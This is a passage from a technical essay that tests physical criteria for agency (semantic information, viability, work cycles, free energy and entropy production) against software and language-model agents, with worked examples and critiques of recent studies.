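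4. Copy the agent and change something that the chosen states leave out, such as a file, the generator state or the order of the cached data. Give both copies the same inputs. If the states are meant to be probabilistic, repeat the runs many times and compare frequencies.
5. If the copies behave differently, add the missing variable to the states or treat it as an input. Measure any remaining gap in bits. If they behave alike, try leaving out more, but keep enough parts to describe how the program works.
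6. Repeat the final calculation with the closest reasonable alternatives, including one with the generator state and one without it. If the system counts as an agent under only some of them, report the choice of states as part of the verdict.

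## Restating the criteria over computational states

Once an investigator has chosen a program's states, the criteria can refer to those states instead of to molecules and energy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's criterion needs the least rewriting, because much of it applies to any dynamical system, meaning anything with a set of states and a rule for how they change. Kauffman's work cycle and the free energy principle are harder to translate, and all three criteria lose some of their physical content when restated this way.

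### Semantic information step by step

The calculation has six steps:

1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, and choose a timescale τ. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest anything from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.
2. Write down a starting distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each state of the system together with each state of the environment. This distribution fixes their mutual information, I(X; Y).
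3. Let both run for the time τ and calculate the system's viability. The default formula is V = −S(X_τ), the negative of the Shannon entropy of the system's final state. A system that is sure to end up in one particular state scores zero, which is the maximum. A system that could end up almost anywhere scores far below zero.
4. Go back to the start and scramble the correlations by replacing p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). Each state of the system is then as common as before but has no connection with the state of the environment. Run everything again under the same rules.
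5. Subtract the scrambled viability from the actual one. The difference, ΔV, is the value of the information.
6. Scramble only some of the correlations, by merging environmental states that the system could previously tell apart. Of all the mergers that leave the viability unchanged, find the one that preserves the least mutual information. What remains is the amount of semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose negative entropy partly because physicists can relate it to heat and work. Using it also means they don't have to list the states in which a system is alive, which would be infeasible for a bacterium. They cite an estimate that for every arrangement of *E. coli*'s atoms that makes a living cell, there are about 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements in total. A system with high entropy spreads its probability over so many states that very little can fall on such a small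 set. Low entropy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for staying alive.

They tried the method on a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows where the food is, walks towards it, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Its knowledge is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one step of itself, so it makes no difference which of the three middle locations has the food. Merging those three leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information, with a value of 22.1 bits of viability.

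In a second version, the agent walks away from the food. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is now −13.7. The amount of semantic information includes every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of their measures is best for identifying agents. The choice matters because a program that used excellent information to destroy itself would score high on the amount and low on the value.

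### A forager made of software

Suppose a program runs on a shared machine. Every hour, a scheduler puts an allowance of processing time, which serves as the program's food, into one of two folders, left or right, with equal probability. The program can open only one folder. If it finds the allowance, it is still running at the end of the hour with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.5. Its memory holds one correct bit about which folder to open and another about whether a printer on another floor has paper, which doesn't affect the program's chance of still running.

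Viability here is the probability that the program is still running after an hour. With its memory intact, the program always opens the right folder, so its viability is 0.9. An investigator could scramble the correlations by starting a thousand copies, each with its own folders and printer, and shuffling their memories among them. Each copy would then open the right folder half the time, and its viability would be ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. About 700 copies would still be running after an hour, instead of about 900.

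| What the memory still matches | Bits preserved | Chance of still running |
|---|---|---|
| Folder and printer | 2 | 0.9 |
| Folder only | 1 | 0.9 |
| Printer only | 1 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.7 |

The value of the information is 0.2, and one of the two bits is semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of semantic to total information the semantic efficiency, which is one half here. They also describe a case with much lower semantic efficiency, in which a system has 1,001 bits of information about its environment and only the one about food affects its survival.

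The calculation uses only probabilities and bits, not energy, so the result would be the same on a chip that gave off twice as much heat.

The folder bit was in memory from the start, so it is stored information. A program might instead begin the hour knowing nothing and read a notice that names the right folder. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure information acquired along the way with transfer entropy,

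I(X at t + 1; Y at t | X at t)

which is how much the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state, for someone who already knows the system's present state. If the investigator garbles the notice, the program's chance of survival again falls to 0.7, so it has one bit of what they call observed semantic information. In a language-model agent, the files would hold stored information, and the replies from tools such as web search would supply observed information.

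The starting distribution can matter more than anything in the program. Suppose the scheduler always uses the left folder, and a programmer has written "open left" into the code. The program survives as well as the forager, but it has no semantic information, because nothing varies and there are no correlations to scramble. Anyone who wants to test a single AI agent in the one world where it operates has to decide which other worlds to compare that world with. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the starting distribution that makes information most valuable to the system, since this shows what the system is best fitted for. Even the widest search would find no semantic information in the "open left" program, because it does the same thing in every world.

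### A deleted program with a perfect score

The forager's viability was its probability of still running, and not the default formula. The default goes wrong on computers.

If the machine sets a program's memory to zeros when it deletes the program, the memory is in one fixed state, so its entropy is zero and its viability is also zero, the highest possible score. A program that is certain to be running in one known state scores zero too. The forager, which has a 90% chance of survival, scores −0.469 bits, which is worse than the score of a program that the scheduler is certain to delete.

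The fault can even reverse the value of information. Suppose a running program is equally likely to be in any of 256 states, because it could be in the middle of various jobs. Survival then adds eight bits of uncertainty, which deletion removes. The bit that leads the forager to food therefore lowers the forager's viability by making it more likely to survive.

| State while running | State after deletion | Viability with correct memory | Viability with scrambled memory | Value of information |
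|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One (all zeros) | −0.469 | −0.881 | +0.412 |
| 256 equally likely | One (all zeros) | −7.669 | −6.481 | −1.188 |
| One | 100 bits of random leftovers | −10.469 | −30.881 | +20.412 |

The last row shows how Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation avoids the problem. They give the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits, reasoning that there are many more ways of being dead than of being alive. This is reasonable for an organism, whose body can fall apart in many ways, but a wiped memory has only one possible state. If the machine instead left the memory full of other programs' random data, the formula would again rank survival above deletion. The value of the forager's information would then depend on what the operating system does with a deleted program's memory.

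Counting the physical arrangements inside each computational state would not help much, because a memory cell has roughly as many when it holds a 0 as when it holds a 1.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge the general weakness that a system can have low entropy and still be very unlikely to be in a viable state. They also point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could keep a good score while turning into something else. This is hardly a practical worry with animals, but a technician can make a similar change to a computer in a few seconds by replacing a chess engine with a calculator.

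### Who chooses the states that count as survival?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a repair. The investigator specifies a viability set A, made up of the states in which the system still exists or can maintain itself, and defines viability as the probability of being in it:

V = P(X_τ ∈ A)

The forager then scores 0.9 and a deleted program scores 0, as they should. Engineers can also use this version. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) builds on it and notes that someone must specify the set before the calculation begins. The designers of a drug delivery system know what it is for, so they can presumably specify the set with little disagreement.

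For the forager, different sets give very different answers:

- If A contains the states in which the program is running on this machine, the forager has one bit of semantic information.
- If A contains the states in which a copy of its code exists anywhere, and a backup in another city is 99.99 per cent safe whether or not the program finds its food, the forager has none.
- If A contains the states in which the program is running and has correctly reported whether the printer has paper, both bits are semantic.

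The mathematics allows the last set, though it looks like cheating. An investigator could define a chess engine as existing only while it is winning, and all its information about openings would then count as information it needs to survive. This brings back the externally assigned goals that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

They accept that the scientist supplies the viability function, but give three reasons to prefer this to supplying a goal. A viability function has to be well defined for any physical system, "whether a rock, a human, a city, a galaxy", whereas a utility function usually fits one situation. A system almost always has to stay in existence to achieve its other goals, so a reasonable viability function captures what nearly all goals share. It may also be possible to derive viability from the dynamics of the system and its environment.

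The appeal to universality works for negative entropy but not for the repaired version, because an investigator has to write a separate list of states for each system, which makes viability about as specific to the situation as a utility function. The claim that other goals depend on staying viable is plausible for animals but weaker for programs. A script that sorts a file and then exits achieves its purpose by ending, and an agent that has to finish a task could do so just as well through a copy.

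Deriving viability from the dynamics is the most promising idea. *The Physics of Life*, which Kolchinsky co-authored, puts it more strongly than the 2018 paper did, describing viability as an emergent property of the agent's own dynamics rather than something imposed from outside. One could, for instance, define viability as avoiding a death-like attractor, a condition that a system falls into and does not leave. Deletion looks like such an attractor for the forager, because a deleted program does not write itself back into memory.

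Whether deletion is a trap, meaning a state that the program never leaves, depends on how much of the world the investigator includes in the system. If a technician restores the program from a backup every morning, deletion is more like sleep than death. The sorting script also ends in a state that it never leaves, but it does so after doing exactly what its programmer wanted. An investigator can therefore find the traps by studying the dynamics, but must use judgement to decide which of them count as death. This is easy for a bacterium because nearly all of its traps are forms of death.

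Two other proposals do without a viability function. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, keeps the scrambling but measures how much it changes the future path of the whole system, whether or not anything survives. If the forager displayed a warning whenever the printer ran out of paper, the printer bit would count. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) proves that, under its own definition, the total semantic information in a process equals its statistical complexity, which is the average number of bits that the simplest machine able to predict the process has to store. The red and green lamp used earlier to explain closure would have one bit, because it stores its next colour. Both proposals avoid defining survival, but they can't separate the information that keeps a system going from the rest, and that separation was the reason for linking semantic information with agency.

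### Two million simulated lives

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents*, applied the theory to a more lifelike forager. It moves at constant speed across a square field with about a thousand items of food, constantly burning fuel. It collects any item within a distance r. It can sense food up to a distance R, four times r, and turns towards any it senses. Each item refills a tenth of its tank, and it dies when the tank is empty.

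Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sense of direction. The noise level η runs from 0, for a perfect sensor, to 1, for a forager that sets off in a random direction. Each sighting of food supplies log₂(1/η) bits. They tried 200 noise levels and simulated 10,000 lives at each, each starting with half a tank. Viability was the average lifetime divided by the time a full tank lasts without food.

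With an accurate sensor the forager lived for about 15 of these units. Moderate noise made little difference. Beyond a certain level, lifetimes fell steeply, and their formula gives about 0.83 units for a forager with a completely random sensor. The drop begins at

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

For r/R = ¼ this is a noise level of about 0.08, at which the forager is at most 14.5 degrees off course and still passes close enough to collect the food. At higher noise levels it sometimes misses. It therefore needs about 3.6 bits from each sighting, and any further information is almost entirely wasted.

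The number of bits the forager needs depends only on the ratio of the distance at which it can collect food to the distance at which it can sense it, not on its speed, how fast it burns fuel or how much energy the food contains. If the forager could collect food from half its sensing distance, it could be 30 degrees off course and would need only 2.6 bits. The threshold did not change when the forager wandered at random between sightings or followed two other search patterns taken from studies of animals.

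In the model, a forager could persist without semantic information when food was easy to find. At the speed used for the main results, 20 in the model's units, a blind forager dies quickly. The same formula gives a lifetime of 5 at a speed of 45, and the lifetime grows without limit as the speed approaches 50. At that point, a forager that chooses its directions at random finds food as fast as it burns fuel, so it is practically immortal without knowing where the food is. A program on a machine with unlimited processing time is in a similar position.

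The results also expose a difficulty in the original definition. Even below the threshold, noise slightly affects lifetime, because a forager that is a little off course travels a little further to its food. If viability has to stay exactly the same, no noise is allowed, and a perfect sense of direction contains infinitely many bits. Sowinski and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for the bend in the curve, where each additional bit adds the most to the forager's lifetime. Anyone who measures the semantic information of real software will probably need a similar tolerance and have to state its size.

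Sowinski and colleagues call the forager's viability "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from inside the model. That fairly describes the simulation, where an empty tank stops the forager. But the fuel is a number between 0 and 1, and it matters only because a programmer wrote a rule that ends the run when the number reaches 0. Like Abbott's simulated rabbit, the forager could starve without changing how reliably the computer stored the forager's position.

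*The Physics of Life* reports similar thresholds in Daisyworld, a model of a planet whose living things help regulate its climate, and in networks of coupled oscillators. The oscillator result supports the claim that the method works for any dynamical system. It also suggests that a threshold alone is weak evidence of agency, since few people would call a network of oscillators an agent.

The restated criterion loses the connection between viability and heat. In the original version, viability and information are both amounts of entropy, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert can divide one by the other to see whether information is worth the minimum energy needed to acquire it. They imagine a system that knows which of two places has a hamburger containing a million joules. Acquiring the bit takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, and having it saves half a million joules on average, enough in principle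 to remove about 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy at 300 kelvins. Dividing the software forager's 0.2 by its two bits gives a change in probability of 0.1 per bit, which no law of physics converts into joules.

### From work cycles to budgets

A program's closest equivalent to the energy that drives Kauffman's work cycle is a budget of computing resources, such as processor time, memory, or credits to rent them.

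Suppose an AI agent starts the day with 100 credits. It spends 60 on computing to answer customers' questions and earns 80 from them. It then spends 15 on renewing its server and checking its files for damage. It ends the day with 105 credits and its files in order, so it can repeat the cycle. The customers' payments fund the maintenance, much as expanding gas drives the recompression in an engine. At this rate, after 20 days the agent has 100 credits to spare and can start a second agent like itself. Reproduction requires these credits as well as a copy of the files, because the copy can't run without a budget.

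Sowinski and colleagues' forager has a simpler budget. It uses 0.02 of a tank at every time step and gains 0.1 from each item of food, so one item lasts five steps. But it never reproduces, and it uses nothing for repairs.

A script can also play the role of a constraint in Kauffman's account, such as the steam cylinder. The agent might spend 10 credits writing a script that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. It could then answer more questions per credit, and some of the savings could go toward writing better scripts. Two programs that each restart the other after a crash would form a small closure of constraints, since each depends on something the other maintains. A competent programmer could write such a pair in an afternoon, so the restated requirement is probably much easier to meet than the original.

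Energy is conserved, but an administrator can turn 100 credits into a million by typing a different number. Abbott's comparison between energy and threads failed for a similar reason. A budget can serve as the equivalent of energy only if something the program can't edit enforces it. Processor time is the closest equivalent, since a chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, no matter who owns it.

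The translation also loses the second law, which sets a maximum efficiency for any engine working between two given temperatures. There is no comparable limit on how much an agent can earn from 60 credits' worth of computing, because that depends on what customers will pay.

### From free energy to utility and information costs

Variational free energy needs hardly any translation because it is already a statistical quantity, but the boundary does. A cell's membrane physically separates the inside from the outside, whereas a program's Markov blanket would consist of its input and output variables, which an engineer can reroute without touching the hardware. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) turns self-maintenance into a training objective that combines curiosity with control over the future, but concedes that the definition rests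 on "rather weak formal grounds".

A different kind of free energy describes how a decision-maker with limited resources chooses. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish it from variational free energy, which measures how far beliefs and actions depart from a reference model. They say the two share a name mainly because both combine an energy-like average with a constant times an entropy. In physics the formula is F = E − TS, where E is the energy of a system, T its temperature and S its entropy.

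Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, begin with real physics. Pushing a single molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work of at least −k_B T ln p, which for p = ½ is the Landauer bound. They then observe that setting a coin to heads, closing a door or turning a train around can fix just as much information, but at a different price per bit. From there they let the cost be in "dollars, time or any arbitrary scale of effort". The decision-maker chooses the probabilities p(x) of its possible actions x so as to maximise

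Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p₀(x)]

U(x) is the utility of an action, and p₀(x) is the probability of choosing it before any deliberation. The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final and initial choice probabilities, which measures how much information processing the change required. A larger β gives this divergence less weight relative to expected utility. The optimal distribution is p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)), which has the same form as the distribution of molecules over energy levels in a gas.

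Suppose the software forager has to work out where its food is instead of finding the answer in memory. Its utility is its chance of survival, 0.9 for the right folder and 0.5 for the wrong one, and it starts with no preference. If β is 5, the options compare as follows:

| Chance of opening the right folder | Expected utility | Information cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no deliberation) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
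| 88% (the optimum) | 0.852 | 0.066 | 0.787 |
| 100% (certainty) | 0.900 | 0.139 | 0.761 |

The forager does best by thinking for a while and then taking a small risk. As β grows, the optimum approaches certainty. The forager guesses when β is zero and favours the wrong folder when β is negative.

Ortega and Braun also give β a meaning unrelated to temperature. Suppose a decision-maker draws options at random, remembers the best one so far and stops after a set number of draws. Ortega and Braun prove that its choices come to resemble those in the formula, with β corresponding to the number of draws. In their example, somebody draws numbers from 1 to 10, most of them near 5, and loses 0.02 points for each draw. The best plan is to stop after about 35 draws, when the chance of a higher number no longer justifies losing another 0.02 points.

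In the gas, T is a temperature measurable with a thermometer, and a physical constant converts information into joules. In the restated version, a modeller chooses β or estimates it from behaviour. Language models have a similar setting, which engineers call "temperature". Raising it makes the model's output more random without heating the chip.

Utilities also differ from a molecule's energy levels, which follow from measurable forces, because someone has to specify U. The forager's utility was its chance of survival, so the formula happened to describe self-maintenance. If U were the number of chess games won or lost, the same formula would describe a player trying to win or lose. The formula doesn't favour the program's own persistence, so anyone who wants to use it as a criterion of agency has to add that requirement separately.

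## Calculating entropy production from a program's own states

The criteria lose much of their physical content when restated in terms of computational states, but physicists have a formula for entropy production that doesn't require heat or temperature. It uses only the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so an investigator can apply it to any program whose steps involve chance. Because the result has the same name and units as the physical quantity, readers may take it for a measure of dissipation inside the program.

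### Three states in a circle

Let πᵢ be the share of time that a program spends in state i in the long run, and pᵢⱼ the probability that it moves from i to j at the next step. The flow from i to j is Jᵢⱼ = πᵢpᵢⱼ, the share of all steps that go from i to j. The entropy production per step is

σ = Σ (Jᵢⱼ − Jⱼᵢ) ln (Jᵢⱼ / Jⱼᵢ)

with each pair of states counted once. Every term multiplies the net flow between two states by the logarithm of the ratio of the forward flow to the reverse flow. The total is never negative. It is zero only under detailed balance, when every transition is as frequent as its reverse.

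Suppose a program has three states, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. At each step it moves forward (from A to B, B to C or C to A) with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2. It spends a third of its time in each state, so between any two neighbours the forward flow is 0.267 and the reverse flow is 0.067. The net flow is 0.2, and the natural logarithm of the ratio of forward to reverse flow is ln 4, or 1.386. Their product is 0.277, and adding up the three pairs gives an entropy production of 0.83 nats per step.

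This number measures how easily someone could tell a record of the program from the same record played backwards. A typical record of ten steps has eight forward and two back. The program is 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely to produce that record as its reverse.

If a programmer changes both probabilities to 0.5, the forward and reverse flows become equal and the entropy production falls to zero. The chip stays as hot as before, because it still draws a random number and updates a variable at every step. At 300 kelvins, 0.83 nats would correspond to about 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At a billion steps a second, that is a few trillionths of a watt, while the chip may draw 400 watts.

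### When the number limits real heat

For some systems the formula does give the real heat. One example is a charged particle that hops between three sites on a tiny ring in warm water, while a constant electric force pushes it in one direction around the ring. When the particle hops forward, the force does work on it and the water absorbs the energy as heat. To hop back, the particle must take the same amount of energy from the water, which happens less often. Forward hops are exp(Q/k_BT) times as frequent as backward ones, where Q is the heat that a forward hop releases. Physicists call this relation local detailed balance. Despite the name, it holds in many systems that break detailed balance, including this one. If 80 per cent of the hops go forward, each forward hop releases k_BT ln 4 of heat, and the average over all hops is 0.83 k_BT.

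*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) adds the condition that the states include nothing like momentum, which changes sign when time is reversed. A planet shows why this matters. It passes through the three thirds of its orbit in the same order every time, so a record of its positions has a clear direction, but it gives off practically no heat by orbiting. An orbit in the opposite direction is equally possible.

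If an observer can see only some of a system's states, the entropy production calculated from them is a lower limit on the physical entropy production, because the missing detail can hide irreversibility but cannot create it. Sagawa suggests that a figure calculated from a language model's text might be a lower limit on the entropy production of its hardware, if the hardware's full physical state meets the theory's assumptions. How close this limit would be to the real value is an open question.

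A clocked computer does not meet those assumptions. Manzano and colleagues point out that an outside clock signal drives it, that many of its transitions go only one way, and that it may contain driven parts that a list of computational states leaves out. Running the machine backwards would also require running the clock signal backwards, and the machine's behavior under that reversed signal cannot be predicted from the program's transition probabilities.

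A clocked machine could in principle run the 0.8/0.2 program with almost no entropy production. Suppose it has a memory cell that fluctuates thermally, reading "forward" 80 per cent of the time and "back" 20 per cent, and at each tick the machine moves the program as the cell indicates. Anyone who knows the new state and the cell's reading can work out the old state, so the step is logically reversible. Because A, B and C are equally common, the new state carries no information about the cell, which can go back to fluctuating without any loss of information. If the process is slow enough, the heat flowing in and out nearly cancels, yet the calculation from the program's states still gives 0.83 nats a step. The calculated number is therefore not even a lower limit on a clocked computer's entropy production.

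Wolpert and colleagues describe a thermodynamic uncertainty relation, under which a steady, undriven system must produce more entropy the more regular its motion is. The minimum entropy production is twice the square of the average current divided by its variance. If the particle on the ring made exactly one hop per tick, its net progress would average 0.6 sites per tick with a variance of 0.64, and the minimum would be 1.125 nats. This limit does not apply to a clocked machine, because the clock supplies the regularity.

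If the program always moves forward, the reverse flow is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite. But each state has exactly one predecessor, so the step is logically reversible and could in principle run with almost no heat. Manzano and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a clocked machine's entropy production has a positive minimum. One condition is that the program's step does more than rearrange its states. This program's step only rearranges them, so the result sets no such minimum for it.

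To avoid such infinities, Manzano and colleagues use a different reverse process. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the program is to have come from each possible previous state, whereas the formula for σ uses the probability that the program will step back. If the one-way program is in B, for example, it certainly came from A. With this reverse process, entropy production is zero for all three versions of the program once they reach a steady state.

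| Chance of moving forward | Chance of moving back | Score from the program's own reverse steps | Score from Bayes' rule, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 nats | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

Anyone who reports the entropy production of a program therefore needs to state what "reverse" means.

### Texts in reverse order

The formula for σ doesn't work for a language model because the model's text only grows. Sagawa instead compares the probabilities of whole texts. The model calculates the probability of writing a text's pieces in their original order and in reverse order. The entropy production for that text is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. Its average over texts that the model itself writes cannot be negative.

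Sagawa tried this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on about 500 texts of 120 tokens each. Reversing the texts token by token gave high scores, but mainly because reversed text such as "book a is This" is ungrammatical. The scores were much lower when Sagawa reversed only the order of the sentences.

In another test, five newer models each wrote 100 four-sentence stories with a chain of events, such as a glass that slips, falls, breaks and leaves a stain, and 100 sets of unconnected facts about things such as a library. GPT-2 tended to give the stories higher scores. The difference was statistically significant for three of the five models, and for all five when Qwen3-4B-Base, which is larger than GPT-2, did the scoring.

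Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, accepts these measurements but disputes their interpretation. When one model scores another's text, no theorem determines which value counts as zero. Taguchi supplied a reference point by scoring all 24 orders of each text's four sentences and finding where the original order ranked. Causal order could explain only 8 to 15 per cent of the original order's distance from the middle of the ranking. The rest arose because the model had written the sentences in that order.

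Even if the score did isolate causal order, it would be a strange sign of agency, because a breaking glass has a clear direction in time but no goal.

Including the model's memory in the state can make the score infinite. Sagawa gives the example of a memory that doubles its value at each step and adds three times the new input. The memory goes from 0 to 3 to 12 if the inputs are 1 and then 2, and from 0 to 6 to 15 if they are 2 and then 1. Reversing the inputs does not take the memory back through its earlier values, so the full record of inputs and memory values never occurs in reverse.

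### Agents that come close to detailed balance

An agent that keeps only its latest answer can return to earlier states, so the original formula is usable again. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) studies agents of this kind and reports that their transitions tend towards detailed balance, the condition under which entropy production is zero.

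In Song and colleagues' first task, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1, B as 2 and so on) and had to reply with another such word. For example, WIZARDS could lead to BUZZY. The reply then became a possible starting word. They collected 20,000 replies from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced thirteen, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

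Under detailed balance, every state f has a potential V(f) that satisfies

ln [p(f → g) / p(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g)

with the units chosen so that no other constant appears. The agent is more likely to move from high potential to low than the other way. Claude went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 attempts, but from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in only 31 of 3,542. PERSONAL therefore has a potential about 4.7 higher than ATTITUDE.

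However, Claude's results were almost certain to pass the test, because its recurring transitions all ran between ATTITUDE and one other word. A system with no closed loops of three or more states satisfies detailed balance in the long run, whatever its transition probabilities are.

Detailed balance requires that, around any loop of three words, the three forward probabilities have the same product as the three reverse ones. The 0.8/0.2 program violates this condition, with products of 0.512 and 0.008. For GPT-5 Nano, Song and colleagues found 140 sets of three words with measured transitions in both directions between every pair, which was enough for a meaningful test, and the products agreed to within the sampling error.

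In the second task, which was closer to real work, an agent that used several language models proposed formulas to fit a set of measurements, and each new formula could become the starting point for another. The database contained 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. Song and colleagues chose a potential for each formula to make moves from low to high potential as rare as possible, giving larger increases more weight. The differences in potential had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured log ratios.

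To show how informative such a correlation is, they repeated the fit on two kinds of artificial data. For the first, they kept the number of moves out of each state but randomized the destinations. For the second, they drew new moves from probabilities that obeyed detailed balance exactly.

| Task | Measured correlation | With random destinations | With detailed balance imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
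| Formulas | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Meaningless strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

In the last task, the model predicted the next number in a string of random numbers, and a program used the prediction as the seed for a new random string. Detailed balance failed in this task, so running a language model in a loop does not always produce it.

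### What the missing transitions hide

The correlation of 0.92 covers only the 1,373 pairs of formulas for which the agent had moved in both directions. For the other 18,935 pairs, or 93 per cent of the total, the database contained moves in one direction only.

These one-way pairs make it impossible to calculate the entropy production with any confidence. If the agent left one formula ten times, once for a second formula, and left the second ten times without going back to the first, the probability of the return might be 5 per cent or zero. If it is zero, and the agent keeps using the forward move, that pair alone makes the entropy production infinite. Song and colleagues checked whether the fitted potentials were compatible with the missing returns, and for most pairs they were. But this test was easy to pass, because most one-way pairs rested on a single observed move.

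Song and colleagues also left out pairs whose potentials differed by more than about 10.8, where one direction should be about 50,000 times as likely as the other. This exclusion is reasonable because the database is too small to estimate such a ratio. But the result therefore covers only the part of the agent's behaviour in which returns are fairly common, where detailed balance is most plausible. The result seems robust within that part, since the correlation fell only to 0.82 when they restricted the analysis to formulas that the agent had left at least 50 times.

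### Does the potential represent a goal?

Song and colleagues interpret the potential as a sort of global awareness, which might reflect "how far the LLM perceives it to be from the goal". To see what the potential depends on, they ran an automated search for an explicit formula with 49 parameters that calculates it from a state's form. Of 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5 per cent, 69.56 per cent lowered this potential, 25.83 per cent raised it and the rest left it unchanged.

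The search was rewarded for making upward moves rare, apparently in the same database, so that percentage measures how well the potential fits the data, not how well it predicts new moves. The 5 per cent threshold is also less demanding than it sounds, because even a move made once passes if the agent left that formula fewer than 20 times. The count seems to include each kind of transition only once, however often the agent made it. If detailed balance held exactly, the agent would move up as often as down over a long enough run.

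The results of the word task fit poorly with the idea that low potential means closeness to a goal. The letter values of every valid word add up to 100, so all valid words are equally good answers. Yet when Song and colleagues started each model from 100 different words and strings, including ZZXX, 89 of Claude's runs and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps. This looks more like a bias towards one word than progress towards a goal. In the formula task, the agent also tended towards formulas with low potential even when they did not fit the data better.

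A simpler reading is that the potential describes where the agent tends to end up. For GPT-5 Nano's words, Song and colleagues compared the potential with one calculated only from how much time the agent would spend on each word in the long run, and the averaged values had a correlation of 0.97. Any system with detailed balance has a potential in this sense, including air molecules, which are more common near the ground than high above it. Finding a potential is therefore not evidence of a goal, though it could still help reveal an agent's habits, and a goal might be among the causes of those habits.

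The results also count against using high entropy production as a sign of agency. The agent that proposed sensible formulas came close to detailed balance, and the one that handled meaningless strings did not.

### Optimisers in a reversible world

*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, a post by Daniel C on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, starts from a common picture of an optimiser as something that steers many starting conditions towards a few outcomes. A builder, for example, can turn materials scattered in countless different ways into the same planned house. This seems physically impossible, because the laws of physics are reversible at the finest level, so two different detailed states can never become the same one.

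Daniel C first explains how a second law can arise from reversible physics. Suppose a closed box has 30 detailed states, ten in each of three groups, A, B and C. At each step, every detailed state moves to another, and no two move to the same one. Of the ten in each group, eight go to the next group and two to the previous one, so each group also receives ten. If the details mix well enough that the current group is enough to forecast the next one, an observer who follows only the groups sees the 0.8/0.2 program.

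An observer who knows that the box starts in A initially has no uncertainty about its group. The uncertainty is 0.50 nats after one step and 0.78 after two, and it approaches ln 3, or 1.10. The uncertainty never falls, although the detailed physics loses no information, because tracking only the groups discards details that would improve the forecast. Daniel C derives the general law using Bayes' rule for the reverse process, as Manzano and colleagues do. In this sense, entropy production stops when the uncertainty reaches its maximum, although the box keeps cycling.

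An optimiser can therefore lower the entropy only of a part of the world, and Daniel C distinguishes three ways of doing so. Take ten light switches in unknown positions, which someone wants to turn off:

- The person can push every switch to "off" without looking, which releases heat into the room.
- The person can transfer the positions to a blank memory, which then holds ten random bits.
- If the person already has a correct list of the positions, they can flip only the switches that are on. The list stays as it was, and nothing else has to become more random.

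The same accounting applies to an AI agent. If 100 different starting words all lead to ATTITUDE, the agent's current word loses log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of uncertainty. A log of the earlier words would preserve those bits. Otherwise they must pass into the computer's surroundings, along with at least 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat at 300 kelvins. The second law covers the computer and its surroundings together, so the entropy of the program's own states can fall.

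Daniel C is also troubled that ordinary entropy depends on an observer's probabilities, since a memory's remaining capacity should not change when an observer changes their mind. The post therefore favours algorithmic entropy, which in the simplest case is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the state. A thousand switches that alternate between on and off have low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can print the pattern. Algorithmic entropy does not depend on an observer's probabilities, but somebody still has to choose the groups and how to write them down. No general method can find the shortest program, so in practice an investigator gets only an upper limit on the entropy.

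The three ways of lowering entropy usefully constrain anything that optimises, and they explain why a system can lower entropy by using knowledge instead of releasing heat. But they don't identify agents, because a marble released anywhere in a bowl also turns many starting conditions into one outcome, settling at the bottom and releasing a little heat into the bowl.

### Direction in time and agency

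The formula for σ measures how strongly a record of the chosen states reveals the direction of time. Neuroscientists use it this way too. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) cites *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, a 2021 study by Lynn and colleagues. An estimate from brain recordings is based on transitions between patterns of activity and is far smaller than the brain's metabolic heat. A brain gives off about 20 watts, which at body temperature is roughly 5 × 10²¹ nats a second. In a recording with 1,000 transitions, no ratio of two counts can exceed 1,000, so the largest finite log ratio is about 7 nats.

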